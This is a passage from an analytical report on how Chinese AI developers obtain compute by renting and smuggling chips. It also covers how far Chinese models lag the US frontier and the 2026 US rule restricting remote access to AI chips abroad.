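A single building at Nusajaya may be enough for a frontier run. The four buildings that Epoch AI added to its count in January hold an average of 62,000 H100e each, or about 26,000 B300s, nearly twice the number needed for the low case. The high case would take two buildings, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take three. Buildings on one campus are close enough to average their gradients at every step if the operator installs the fibre. ByteDance and Oracle haven't described the network, but an operator that has spent billions of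 dollars on B300s would have little reason to skimp on the network.

Based on Epoch AI's estimate for October, the whole campus could slightly exceed Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model. But ByteDance would need to have all of the chips and stop using them for anything else, which seems unlikely.

The Tencent lease is harder to judge because the chips are spread over several data centres. If there are five sites with 20,000 Blackwells each, any one of them could finish a low-case run alone. If Oracle instead spread the 100,000 chips evenly over eight sites, each would have 12,500, slightly too few for the low case, and Tencent would have to combine the sites using low-communication training. If this took 1.5 times as much compute, all 100,000 chips would provide an effective total of about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, still above the high case. With Hoppers, the total would be about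 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

One of those sites could be Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that Oracle has the equivalent of 84,000 H100s there, in three buildings that have all been running since April 2026. That is about 35,000 Blackwells, enough for roughly 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. No source identifies the tenant, so Batam is better evidence of what an American provider can build in the region than of what Tencent has.

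### How much China rents in total

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This was more than twice its figure for smuggled chips (452,000) and the largest single part of the 2.8 million H100e it estimated China could use.

ChinaTalk made the estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation like the ones for smuggling. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes, narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count is known, and widest for the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor. It also used tender documents and press reports to add ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. As with smuggling, there is little evidence for choosing that multiplier.

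A companion article instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement lends modest support to the total but is little evidence for the rental figure, because an error there could cancel an error in the figures for smuggled or domestic chips.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a far wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The two ends measure different things. The lower one is compute that journalists have reported Chinese companies renting. The upper one is an estimate of everything on the market that anyone could rent, which King reached by subtraction:

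1. Companies bought about 20 million H100e of AI chips from 2022 to the end of 2025.
2. About 16 million remain after taking out sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services.
3. About 11 million remain after taking out the chips that cloud companies set aside for American frontier laboratories.
4. Sorting through the smaller buyers, whom Epoch AI's data group together as "Other", brings the total to about 9 million.

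Chinese companies could rent all 9 million only if nobody else rented any. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. Even that amount could increase China's AI compute by more than 60 per cent.

The two estimates are only partly independent, because both rely on the same press reports about the same few deals, and King cites ChinaTalk's figure as support. Both also depend heavily on Nusajaya. In the spring of 2026, its 282,000 H100e would have been 42 per cent of King's lower figure if ByteDance was using all of it.

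Cloud companies have better information but keep it private. ChinaTalk asked the four big American providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King knows of no provider that reports the number to the US government. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed rules requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, but the rules never took effect. Subsidiaries and intermediaries make customers even harder to identify. A reader of Nscale's filings, for example, could see that Spring was an important customer without learning that it belonged to ByteDance.

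Both estimates are also several months old. If the last four buildings at Nusajaya opened by October, they added about 300,000 H100e, and Tencent's Oracle lease could add up to 240,000. The earlier totals may already include some of this as planned capacity. Even so, around a million H100e looks more likely for late 2026 than 670,000, and the true number is quite possibly about 1.5 million.

### Does the distance matter?

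ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use chips rented abroad for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data from one place to another. A reader commented on the article that latency between China and an overseas data centre shouldn't hinder training at all, and usually isn't the main obstacle to inference either.

The distance between a customer and a rented cluster abroad seems to matter little for training. Training is sensitive to delays among the chips that are working together, but in a rented cluster those chips are in the same building. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Johor, so a signal takes at least 22 milliseconds each way through optical fibre, and perhaps twice that on a real cable route. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 20 seconds per step, and the chips don't have to wait for a message from Beijing between steps. An engineer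 sends the program and the data at the start, checks the results from time to time and occasionally restarts the job, and would barely notice a delay of a tenth of a second in any of these tasks.

Inference involves more traffic between user and data centre than training does, but a chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer, so an extra tenth of a second of network delay wouldn't bother many people.

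ChinaTalk may instead have been concerned that the million or so H100e in its total are scattered over many sites in several countries. Nobody could train one model on all of them with ordinary methods, but a developer doesn't need all of them. The high case for a late-2026 frontier run takes 98,000 H100s, less than a tenth of that total and about a third of what Nusajaya held in January.

Distance would become a constraint if a developer wanted to combine chips in China and Malaysia in a single training run. The developer would then have to use a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, which nobody has shown to work at frontier scale. Reinforcement learning would be easier to divide. The rented cluster could do the training while older chips in China generate attempts at problems.

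The Financial Times' sources say Alibaba and ByteDance are already training their latest models in Southeast Asia, which is also evidence against the latency argument. The article doesn't give the size of those training runs.

### Moving the data and the weights

The developer has to get its training data to the rented chips, which is easy for text. Stored at four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens take up about 59 terabytes. A 10-gigabit business connection could carry that in 13 hours, and three 20-terabyte hard drives would hold it. The developer could also collect much of the text outside China, since it comes from the public web.

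Video and image datasets are much larger. Five petabytes would take 46 days over the same connection. A courier could fly out with 250 hard drives and deliver the data within a few days. A 100-gigabit line would transfer the data in under five days, and a company paying billions of dollars for chips can easily afford one. Hard drives may still appeal to a smaller tenant, or to one that doesn't want a large transfer to show up on a network.

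Chinese law constrains offshore training more than bandwidth does, as ChinaTalk's reader also suggested. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country. If a Chinese client wants a model customised with its own data, the model must be trained in China.

This rule probably does little to prevent frontier pretraining, which can rely on public text, licensed material and data generated by other models. It would hinder later training stages more, where records of how people use a chatbot can help improve it. A developer can avoid much of the problem by pretraining abroad, then bringing the weights home to train on the sensitive data, which takes far fewer chips.

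A Chinese company can quickly download the weights of a model it trained abroad. The 1-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model takes 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit line. The full training state, which the company needs to continue the run elsewhere, is about 16 terabytes and takes three and a half hours. Once the weights are in China, the company can run the model on H20s or domestic chips, even if its lease on the foreign data centre ends.

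During the run, though, the weights sit on someone else's servers. The data centre's owner has physical access to those servers and could in principle copy the weights. Noah Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor how customers use the chips, but are technically able to. American surveillance law also lets the US government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. Tan suspects this is why Chinese companies mostly rent in other countries rather than in the United States, where renting was also legal.

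Renting in another country offers less protection if the provider is American. Oracle is subject to US law even in Johor, yet ByteDance and Tencent have reportedly chosen it for their largest foreign deals. They must either consider the risk tolerable or have found no other provider that could supply as many chips. Alibaba has less to fear from theft because it publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, though it would still want to protect its training methods and any unreleased models.

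### Holding on to the chips

A frontier run needs the same chips for about three months without a break. That might be hard to get when renting spare capacity by the hour, but the large Chinese tenants have longer leases. According to Noah Tan, much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity will go to Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. A 90-day run takes up only 5 per cent of a five-year lease, which leaves plenty of time for experiments, failed runs and later models.

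Renting also seems to cost no more than smuggling. Tencent's deal with Oracle comes to about $70,000 per chip over five years, or $1.60 an hour. If the chips are Blackwells, renting 14,000 of them for five years would cost about $980 million. Smuggled servers with the same number of B200s would cost around $900 million at the Shanghai distributor's prices, and the buyer would also have to pay for a building, electricity and spare parts.

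The main financial drawback of renting is that the tenant commits itself years ahead. Tencent is paying about 30 per cent of the price, or $2.1 billion, upfront. Its cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, which its chief financial officer attributed to spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments for compute. A company that signs for five years will still be paying for today's chips in 2031, when they will be several generations old.

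The number of chips a company can rent is less restricted than the number it can buy. King notes that American licences for H200s reportedly limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, equal in computing power to about 30,000 B200s. Until November 2026 there was no such limit on renting, and Chinese companies could rent Blackwells, which they couldn't legally buy.

The tenants also need the chips for other work. Alibaba and ByteDance use their Southeast Asian data centres to serve customers outside China, a business both are trying to expand. Tencent's executives said its compute would go first to training larger versions of Hunyuan, its main model, then to running them, and that Tencent might later rent it out.

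This competition for chips would not rule out a frontier run on a cluster as large as Nusajaya. On the October estimate, a low-case run would use about 6 per cent of the campus for 90 days and a high-case run about 18 per cent. A run the size of Grok 4's would use 29 per cent. If ByteDance has only half the campus, those shares double. Tencent would have to stop almost all other work on its Japanese cluster for three months to complete the low-case run.

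The biggest risk for a company renting GPUs abroad is that someone else will end its access. Noah Tan describes cloud access as leverage that Washington could use quickly if Chinese AI came to seem more threatening, but only once, because Chinese companies would then stop relying on it. The November 2026 rule has begun to test this. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days, about the length of one frontier training run, to get a licence after the rule takes effect.

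Providers and host governments have already reacted. Malaysia is advising data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Malaysia has a lot to lose if Chinese tenants leave. Data centres and cloud computing there attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026, and some of the projects depend on Chinese demand (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

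If a lease ended suddenly, a tenant that had sent home each saved copy of the training state would lose at most a few hours or days of progress. Developers already save these copies regularly in case of hardware failures. Finding another cluster would be harder. Continuing a 10²⁶ FLOP run at the same speed takes 14,000 B200s or 33,000 H100s, which few companies in China could free up at short notice. A tenant on a low-priority site could also lose months of experiments that it had planned around the lease.

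ByteDance appears to take the danger seriously. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company was putting a larger share of its budget into Chinese chips, partly to reduce geopolitical risk. DeepSeek had gone further by November 2025, when sources told the Financial Times that it was the exception among leading Chinese developers because it trained its models in China.

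## What have the smuggled and rented chips been used for?

Public sources rarely show what particular smuggled or rented chips were used for. DeepSeek's Blackwells are the main exception. The rest of the evidence is indirect, and consists of estimates of how Chinese companies divide their total computing power among different uses, and what is known about the models they have released.

### China's computing power by source

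In April 2026 Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had the use of about 2.8 million H100e, from four sources.

| Source | H100e (median) | Range | Largest components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | H20s (224,000), H800s (116,000), A100s and A800s (101,000) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | H100s, H200s and B200s |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei's Ascend 910C (499,000) and 910B (202,000) |
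| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | ByteDance's cluster in Johor and other sites in Southeast Asia |

Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of the total. Zakaria puts the world's AI chips at about 20 million H100e, so China's share is about 14 per cent with these chips and 7 per cent without them. The total doesn't depend much on whose estimates one uses. Using Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling (660,000) and the lower end of King's range for rental (670,000) gives 2.7 million, because the two changes nearly cancel out.

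One of Zakaria's readers pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if they counted 8-bit ones. The 16-bit figure is fairly close to the 1.8 million H100e total for Zakaria's three categories inside China, but it isn't clear whether officials counted smuggled chips at all.

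### How much of it goes to training

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, instead added up the work that Chinese AI systems do. He estimated that inference keeps about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest category, at about 50,000, is businesses that use models through a programming interface. Corvino got this number by estimating American business use and assuming that China's was 40 per cent as large. Recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos on Douyin, take about 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial systems take about 45,000, though he trusts that number least.

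Casual users need little compute. Corvino estimates that 300 million people who occasionally ask a chatbot a short question need only about 1,000 H100e in total.

For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and raised that figure by half, because he suspects Chinese laboratories of understating their compute. He then guessed how many runs of various sizes Chinese developers carry out in a year, allowing for five major laboratories, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military bodies, as well as video, image and self-driving models. The total was about 298 million H100e-hours a year, apparently including 50 million for research separate from any finished model. If training clusters run for four months of the year at 80 per cent utilisation, that requires about 128,000 H100e.

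On these figures, inference uses about seven times as many chip-hours as training. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 298 million H100-hours spent on training yield about 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a year of AI training in all of China would use slightly less compute than the estimate for one American model, Grok 4. The total is this small partly because Corvino built it up from DeepSeek-V3, a small run. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 70 million H100-hours, nearly a quarter of his national training total. If a Chinese company has secretly carried out such a run, his training figure is too low.

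Corvino's total for China is also about 2.8 million H100e. He and Zakaria didn't compare notes until they had finished, but the agreement deserves little weight because Corvino's total depends heavily on a guess. He first divided the 237,000 H100e of inference by 55 per cent, because chips in service stand idle for part of the day, and added the training chips to get 558,000 H100e. He then divided that by 20 per cent, his guess at the share of all the chips China has bought that are in use at a given moment. A guess of 10 per cent would have given 5.6 million, and 30 per cent 1.9 million.

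The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The compute actually running is 237,000 H100e for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training, and dividing that sum by 20 per cent gives only 1.4 million. The 20 per cent also refers to chips that China has bought, while Chinese companies rent more than a third of the chips in Zakaria's total.

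The split between inference and training is the more useful result because it doesn't depend on the 20 per cent figure. But it is a rough guess about the whole country, and smuggled and rented chips may be used for training more than the country's other chips are.

### Which chips suit which job

One reason to expect this is that companies gain most by using each chip for the work it does comparatively well. The last column of the table divides each chip's memory bandwidth, which usually limits inference, by its H100-equivalents, which roughly indicate training speed. A high ratio suggests that a chip is better suited to inference.

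| Chip | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Bandwidth per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 27 |
| H200 | 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| B300 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

It takes about 16 H20s to replace one B300 in a training run, but only two in inference limited by memory bandwidth. A company that owns both should therefore train on the B300 and serve customers from the H20s. The choice between a B300 and an Ascend 910C is less clear-cut, because it takes about three Ascends to match the B300's speed and two and a half to match its memory bandwidth. But ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips perform as well as their specifications suggest, and poor software probably matters more in training, where thousands of chips must work together.

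China also has plenty of chips for inference. Zakaria estimates that Nvidia legally sold it about 1.5 million H20s, with a combined memory bandwidth equal to that of 1.8 million H100s. That is probably more bandwidth than all the smuggled chips have. But Blackwells reach the mainland only through smugglers, so developers there have good reason to save them for training.

The limited evidence on how chips are allocated fits this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese-made chips as running inference for popular models and only beginning to power training runs. DeepSeek, too, has used Huawei's chips mainly for inference. Epoch AI finds that DeepSeek and its leading competitors Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

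The argument is weaker for chips abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba can't easily serve foreign customers from H20s in China, so they use their rented Blackwells for both training and inference. Not every buyer of smuggled chips trains models, either. A data-centre operator that rents out servers by the hour will take any paying customer, including those who want to run inference, for which the B300 is excellent.

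### The leading Chinese models

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Chips and place | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Calculated from the company's figures | 2,048 H800s | Company's account |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba), September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative outside estimate | Possibly Southeast Asia | Press report about Alibaba's latest models |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot), January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Outside estimate | Unknown | None |
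| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Calculated from the company's figures | 2,000–2,500 Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia | Analysis of the weights; an American official |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot), 2026 | Unknown | None | Up to 8,000 Blackwells, place unknown | Analysis of the weights |
| Seed models (ByteDance), 2025–26 | Unknown | None | Southeast Asia | Press report |

The estimates for Qwen and Kimi come from Epoch AI, which labels the Qwen3-Max figure speculative. None of the known totals exceeds about a seventh of 10²⁶ FLOP, the low case for a frontier training run in late 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for American models of 2025 are much higher, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, but both are also speculative.

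DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the pretraining compute of V3. The smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These totals cover only pretraining. DeepSeek also trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields before combining them, which must have added a fair amount of compute.

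The 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells in Will DePue's estimate would finish V4-Pro's pretraining in about eight weeks at 40 per cent utilisation.

V4's design also hints that DeepSeek used racks of the kind DePue's method identified. DeepSeek dropped V3's rule that each token be sent to at most four servers. It also rearranged the work so that chips could communicate while computing without slowing down, provided they had 1 gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. A B200 running at its full 8-bit speed would need about 730 gigabytes per second, which the links inside a 72-chip rack can carry but an ordinary data-centre network can't. The evidence is only suggestive, since chips in practice run well below their peak speed and so need less link speed. DeepSeek also says it tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware.

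Much less is known about the other developers. Moonshot said in 2025 that it had trained the original Kimi K2 on H800s, which it could have bought legally. It disputes the documents that show it renting banned servers inside China. ByteDance, whose Seed team develops the models behind the Doubao chatbot, probably rents more computing power than any other Chinese company, but there is no good public figure for how much of it went into any model.

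### DeepSeek's attempts to train on Huawei chips

DeepSeek apparently first tried to train the successor to its R1 model without Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that it had used Huawei's Ascend chips, after encouragement from the Chinese authorities. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but they never completed a successful training run. People familiar with the work blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and inferior software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

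The newspaper called the planned model R2, but DeepSeek released no model by that name. The next model it pretrained from scratch was V4, so the failed run was probably an attempt at V4.

Engineers have since post-trained V4 models on Huawei's chips. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter version on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes similar work on the whole V4 family. In both cases the engineers adjusted all of the model's weights, so they had to divide a very large model among many Ascends and keep the chips synchronised. But post-training takes far less computation than pretraining, and results from a cluster of this size don't show whether 30,000 Ascends would work together reliably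 for months.

Several industry sources told a Chinese newspaper in November that DeepSeek would train its next major model on Huawei Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the newer Ascend 950. This seems to conflict with the report that DeepSeek has no current plans to train on the 160,000 Huawei chips it intends to install in Inner Mongolia. The company may have changed its mind, or it may want a separate cluster for training.

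### How far behind are they?

The most careful public test of V4 comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and gives every student an ability and every question a difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

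probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as V4, scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4-Pro would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

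Most of that difference comes from a few tests, as a selection from CAISI's nine benchmarks shows.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
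| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4-Pro looks close to the frontier on familiar public tests but well behind it on the last three tests. CAISI notes that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was comparable with American models only two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag in reasoning of three to six months.

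CAISI's result deserves more weight than DeepSeek's own, even though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls and so has an interest in whether they appear to work. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly.

Epoch AI found a similar gap with a different set of tests. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

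*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives a shorter lag for the best open-weight models since January 2026. Not all of these models are Chinese, but Chinese developers made the leading ones. Four months seems short for the average gap of 8 points, because Epoch AI puts the frontier's recent progress at 14 points a year, and 8 points would take about seven months at that rate.

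The discrepancy arises because companies release models at intervals, and almost never with equal scores. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than eight months before. The lag is therefore five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the next model above, and more than eight if measured from GPT-5, which is just below. The blogger scaling01 avoids this choice in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by fitting a smooth line through each country's scores and comparing the lines. Kimi K2.6's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so a precise number of months would not be justified with either method.

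By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), because the best American model led by just 2.7 per cent in March. Caixin Global (2026) also reports near parity. But a percentage lead in a score is a poor guide to the lead in time. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 leads Kimi K2.6 by only about 4 per cent, which is nearly six months of progress at the recent pace.

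A reasonable estimate of the gap in spring 2026 is six to eight months. Both sides have released stronger models since then, and telling whether the gap has changed would require comparable measurements for the end of the year.

### Does a shortage of chips explain the lag?

A shortage of chips may explain why Chinese developers are seven months behind, and some of them seem to think it does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on ten days of visits to Chinese AI companies, comes to the same view. But developers who want Washington to relax the controls, or Beijing to let in more H200s, have a reason to stress the shortage.

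DeepSeek probably had enough legal chips to pretrain V4, which makes the simplest version of this explanation hard to believe. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early-2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that the company and its parent owned at least 10,000 H800s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many could pretrain V4-Pro in about a month. The Blackwells may still have made the run faster and cheaper.

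In that case DeepSeek could also have trained a larger model. The same estimate includes 10,000 H100s, and all 20,000 chips could have done about six times as much computation in 90 days. Presumably the company needed most of them for other work. V4-Pro's pretraining takes about 7 million H100-hours, or some 3 per cent of what DeepSeek's estimated stock of Hoppers can provide in a year. The rest has to cover experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. A chip shortage is more likely to reduce experiments and reinforcement learning than to prevent a final training run. V4's weakness on unfamiliar tasks is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

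Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by CSIS. CAISI rated DeepSeek's V4-Pro about level with GPT-5, yet Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's compute is nearly seven times V4-Pro's pretraining compute. Algorithmic progress at that rate explains a factor of only about two over the eight months between the models. Either the GPT-5 estimate is too high, which is possible, or DeepSeek is unusually efficient.

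CSIS gives some reasons to believe the second. Western researchers have reproduced DeepSeek's main innovations, and its staff seem to have trained almost entirely at Chinese universities and companies. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, learned how to make computers run faster through its work in high-frequency trading, and had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls.

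V4 continues in that direction. When handling a million tokens of text, it needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much memory for its record of the earlier text. Such savings are especially useful to a company with too few chips, because they let it serve more customers with the same hardware. CAISI found V4 cheaper to use than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It had earlier found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance.

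Another possible explanation is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. If an exchange averages 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek's share comes to 0.75 billion tokens, or about 0.002% of the 33 trillion on which it pretrained V4-Pro. Distillation on that scale can't replace pretraining, but it could still be valuable afterwards, because a few hundred thousand good examples of how to reason or use software can save a developer a lot of trial and error.

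DeepSeek also uses the word "distillation" in its V4 report, but there it means training the final model to imitate DeepSeek's own specialist models. This method compares the probabilities that the student and teacher models assign to every possible next token, and customers of a closed American model generally can't see that model's full set of probabilities.

Distillation makes the lag harder to interpret. It can shorten the lag by letting a developer skip some of the expensive work, but it could also cause a lag by itself, since nobody can copy a model before it is available. Even a company with plenty of chips would be several months behind if it chose to imitate.

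ByteDance's case suggests that computing power alone doesn't determine how good a company's models are. If it had the use of Nusajaya's 282,000 H100e from January 2026, it had about 50 times the computing power of the Blackwells that DePue thinks produced DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Yet CAISI called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. ByteDance may have used most of its chips for inference and video, and a cluster that opened in January might not produce its best models until later in the year. Even so, the two companies' models evidently differed far less than their likely computing power did.

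### Have the controls held China back?

People who think the controls work can point out that every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, that most of the Chinese runs used about 10²⁵ FLOP or less, and that DeepSeek failed to train on Huawei's chips. IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have a 21- to 49-fold advantage over China in AI computing power produced in 2026, depending on whether Blackwells are measured by their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. On this view, a lag of only seven months shows that the controls have gaps and that tighter controls would lengthen the lag.

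Others take the same seven months as proof that export controls have failed. The US has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, yet DeepSeek almost certainly trained V4 on Blackwells and released the weights publicly. If China can produce such models with about a tenth of the compute of a frontier run, the controls don't seem to be hurting it much.

In 2025, when the argument was about V3 and R1, CSIS partly answered the second view by blaming the first version of the rules. American officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a weaker chip for China. They didn't know the company could make one, the A800, by blowing tiny fuses on a finished A100 to slow it down. Former officials told CSIS that the administration knew by December 2022 that the rules weren't working, ten months before it changed them. There was reportedly almost no large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were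 on sale, because nobody needed it.

That defence no longer applies to V4, which DeepSeek released two and a half years after the rules changed. The legal H800s could still have trained a model of that size, but they begin to fall short at the next step up. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 33,000 H800s, more than a quarter of all that Nvidia ever sold to China. Few developers, if any, can have that many, so a Chinese company that wants to train at the late-2026 frontier has to smuggle chips, rent them, obtain enough licensed H200s, or get Huawei's chips to work.

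## Do the 2026 US rule and tighter enforcement close these routes?

Renting chips abroad was the easiest way for a Chinese developer to reach the late-2026 frontier. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts rental directly and also makes it harder to buy chips in Southeast Asia for smuggling.

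### What the rule requires

A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. The rule also covers data centres serving companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

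Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports, according to Stan. The exemption doesn't cover the restriction on Chinese customers. Oracle could therefore send chips to its own site in Johor without a licence, but would need one if the site would supply ByteDance.

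BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which gives the same figure per chip. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption of 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days.

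| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Training FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

The threshold is so low that a data centre just below it could do at most about three quarters of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in three months. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need more than 40 times the compute that data centre could supply in the same period. INF Tech's cluster of 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia, one of the smallest known rentals, is at least seven times the threshold.

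Splitting a large rental among many small sites might not help. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Sites that train one model together would presumably count as linked, even if they exchanged data as rarely as Decoupled DiLoCo allows. Separate sites used only to answer customers' questions might not count as linked.

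Data-centre operators and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. For ByteDance's cluster in Norway, that would mean investigating who owns the Singaporean subsidiary named on the lease.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt. This could matter a good deal for ByteDance, whose main business depends on them, because the same chips can also train a language model. But recommender systems could hardly account for a cluster as large as Nusajaya. ChinaTalk estimated that running all of China's recommender systems takes about 30,000 H100e, roughly a tenth of what the campus held in January 2026.

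### Existing leases and American data centres

Operators that were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which is weaker than an order to disconnect the customer. An operator that needed no more American chips could in theory accept the penalty, although few large cloud companies could do without them.

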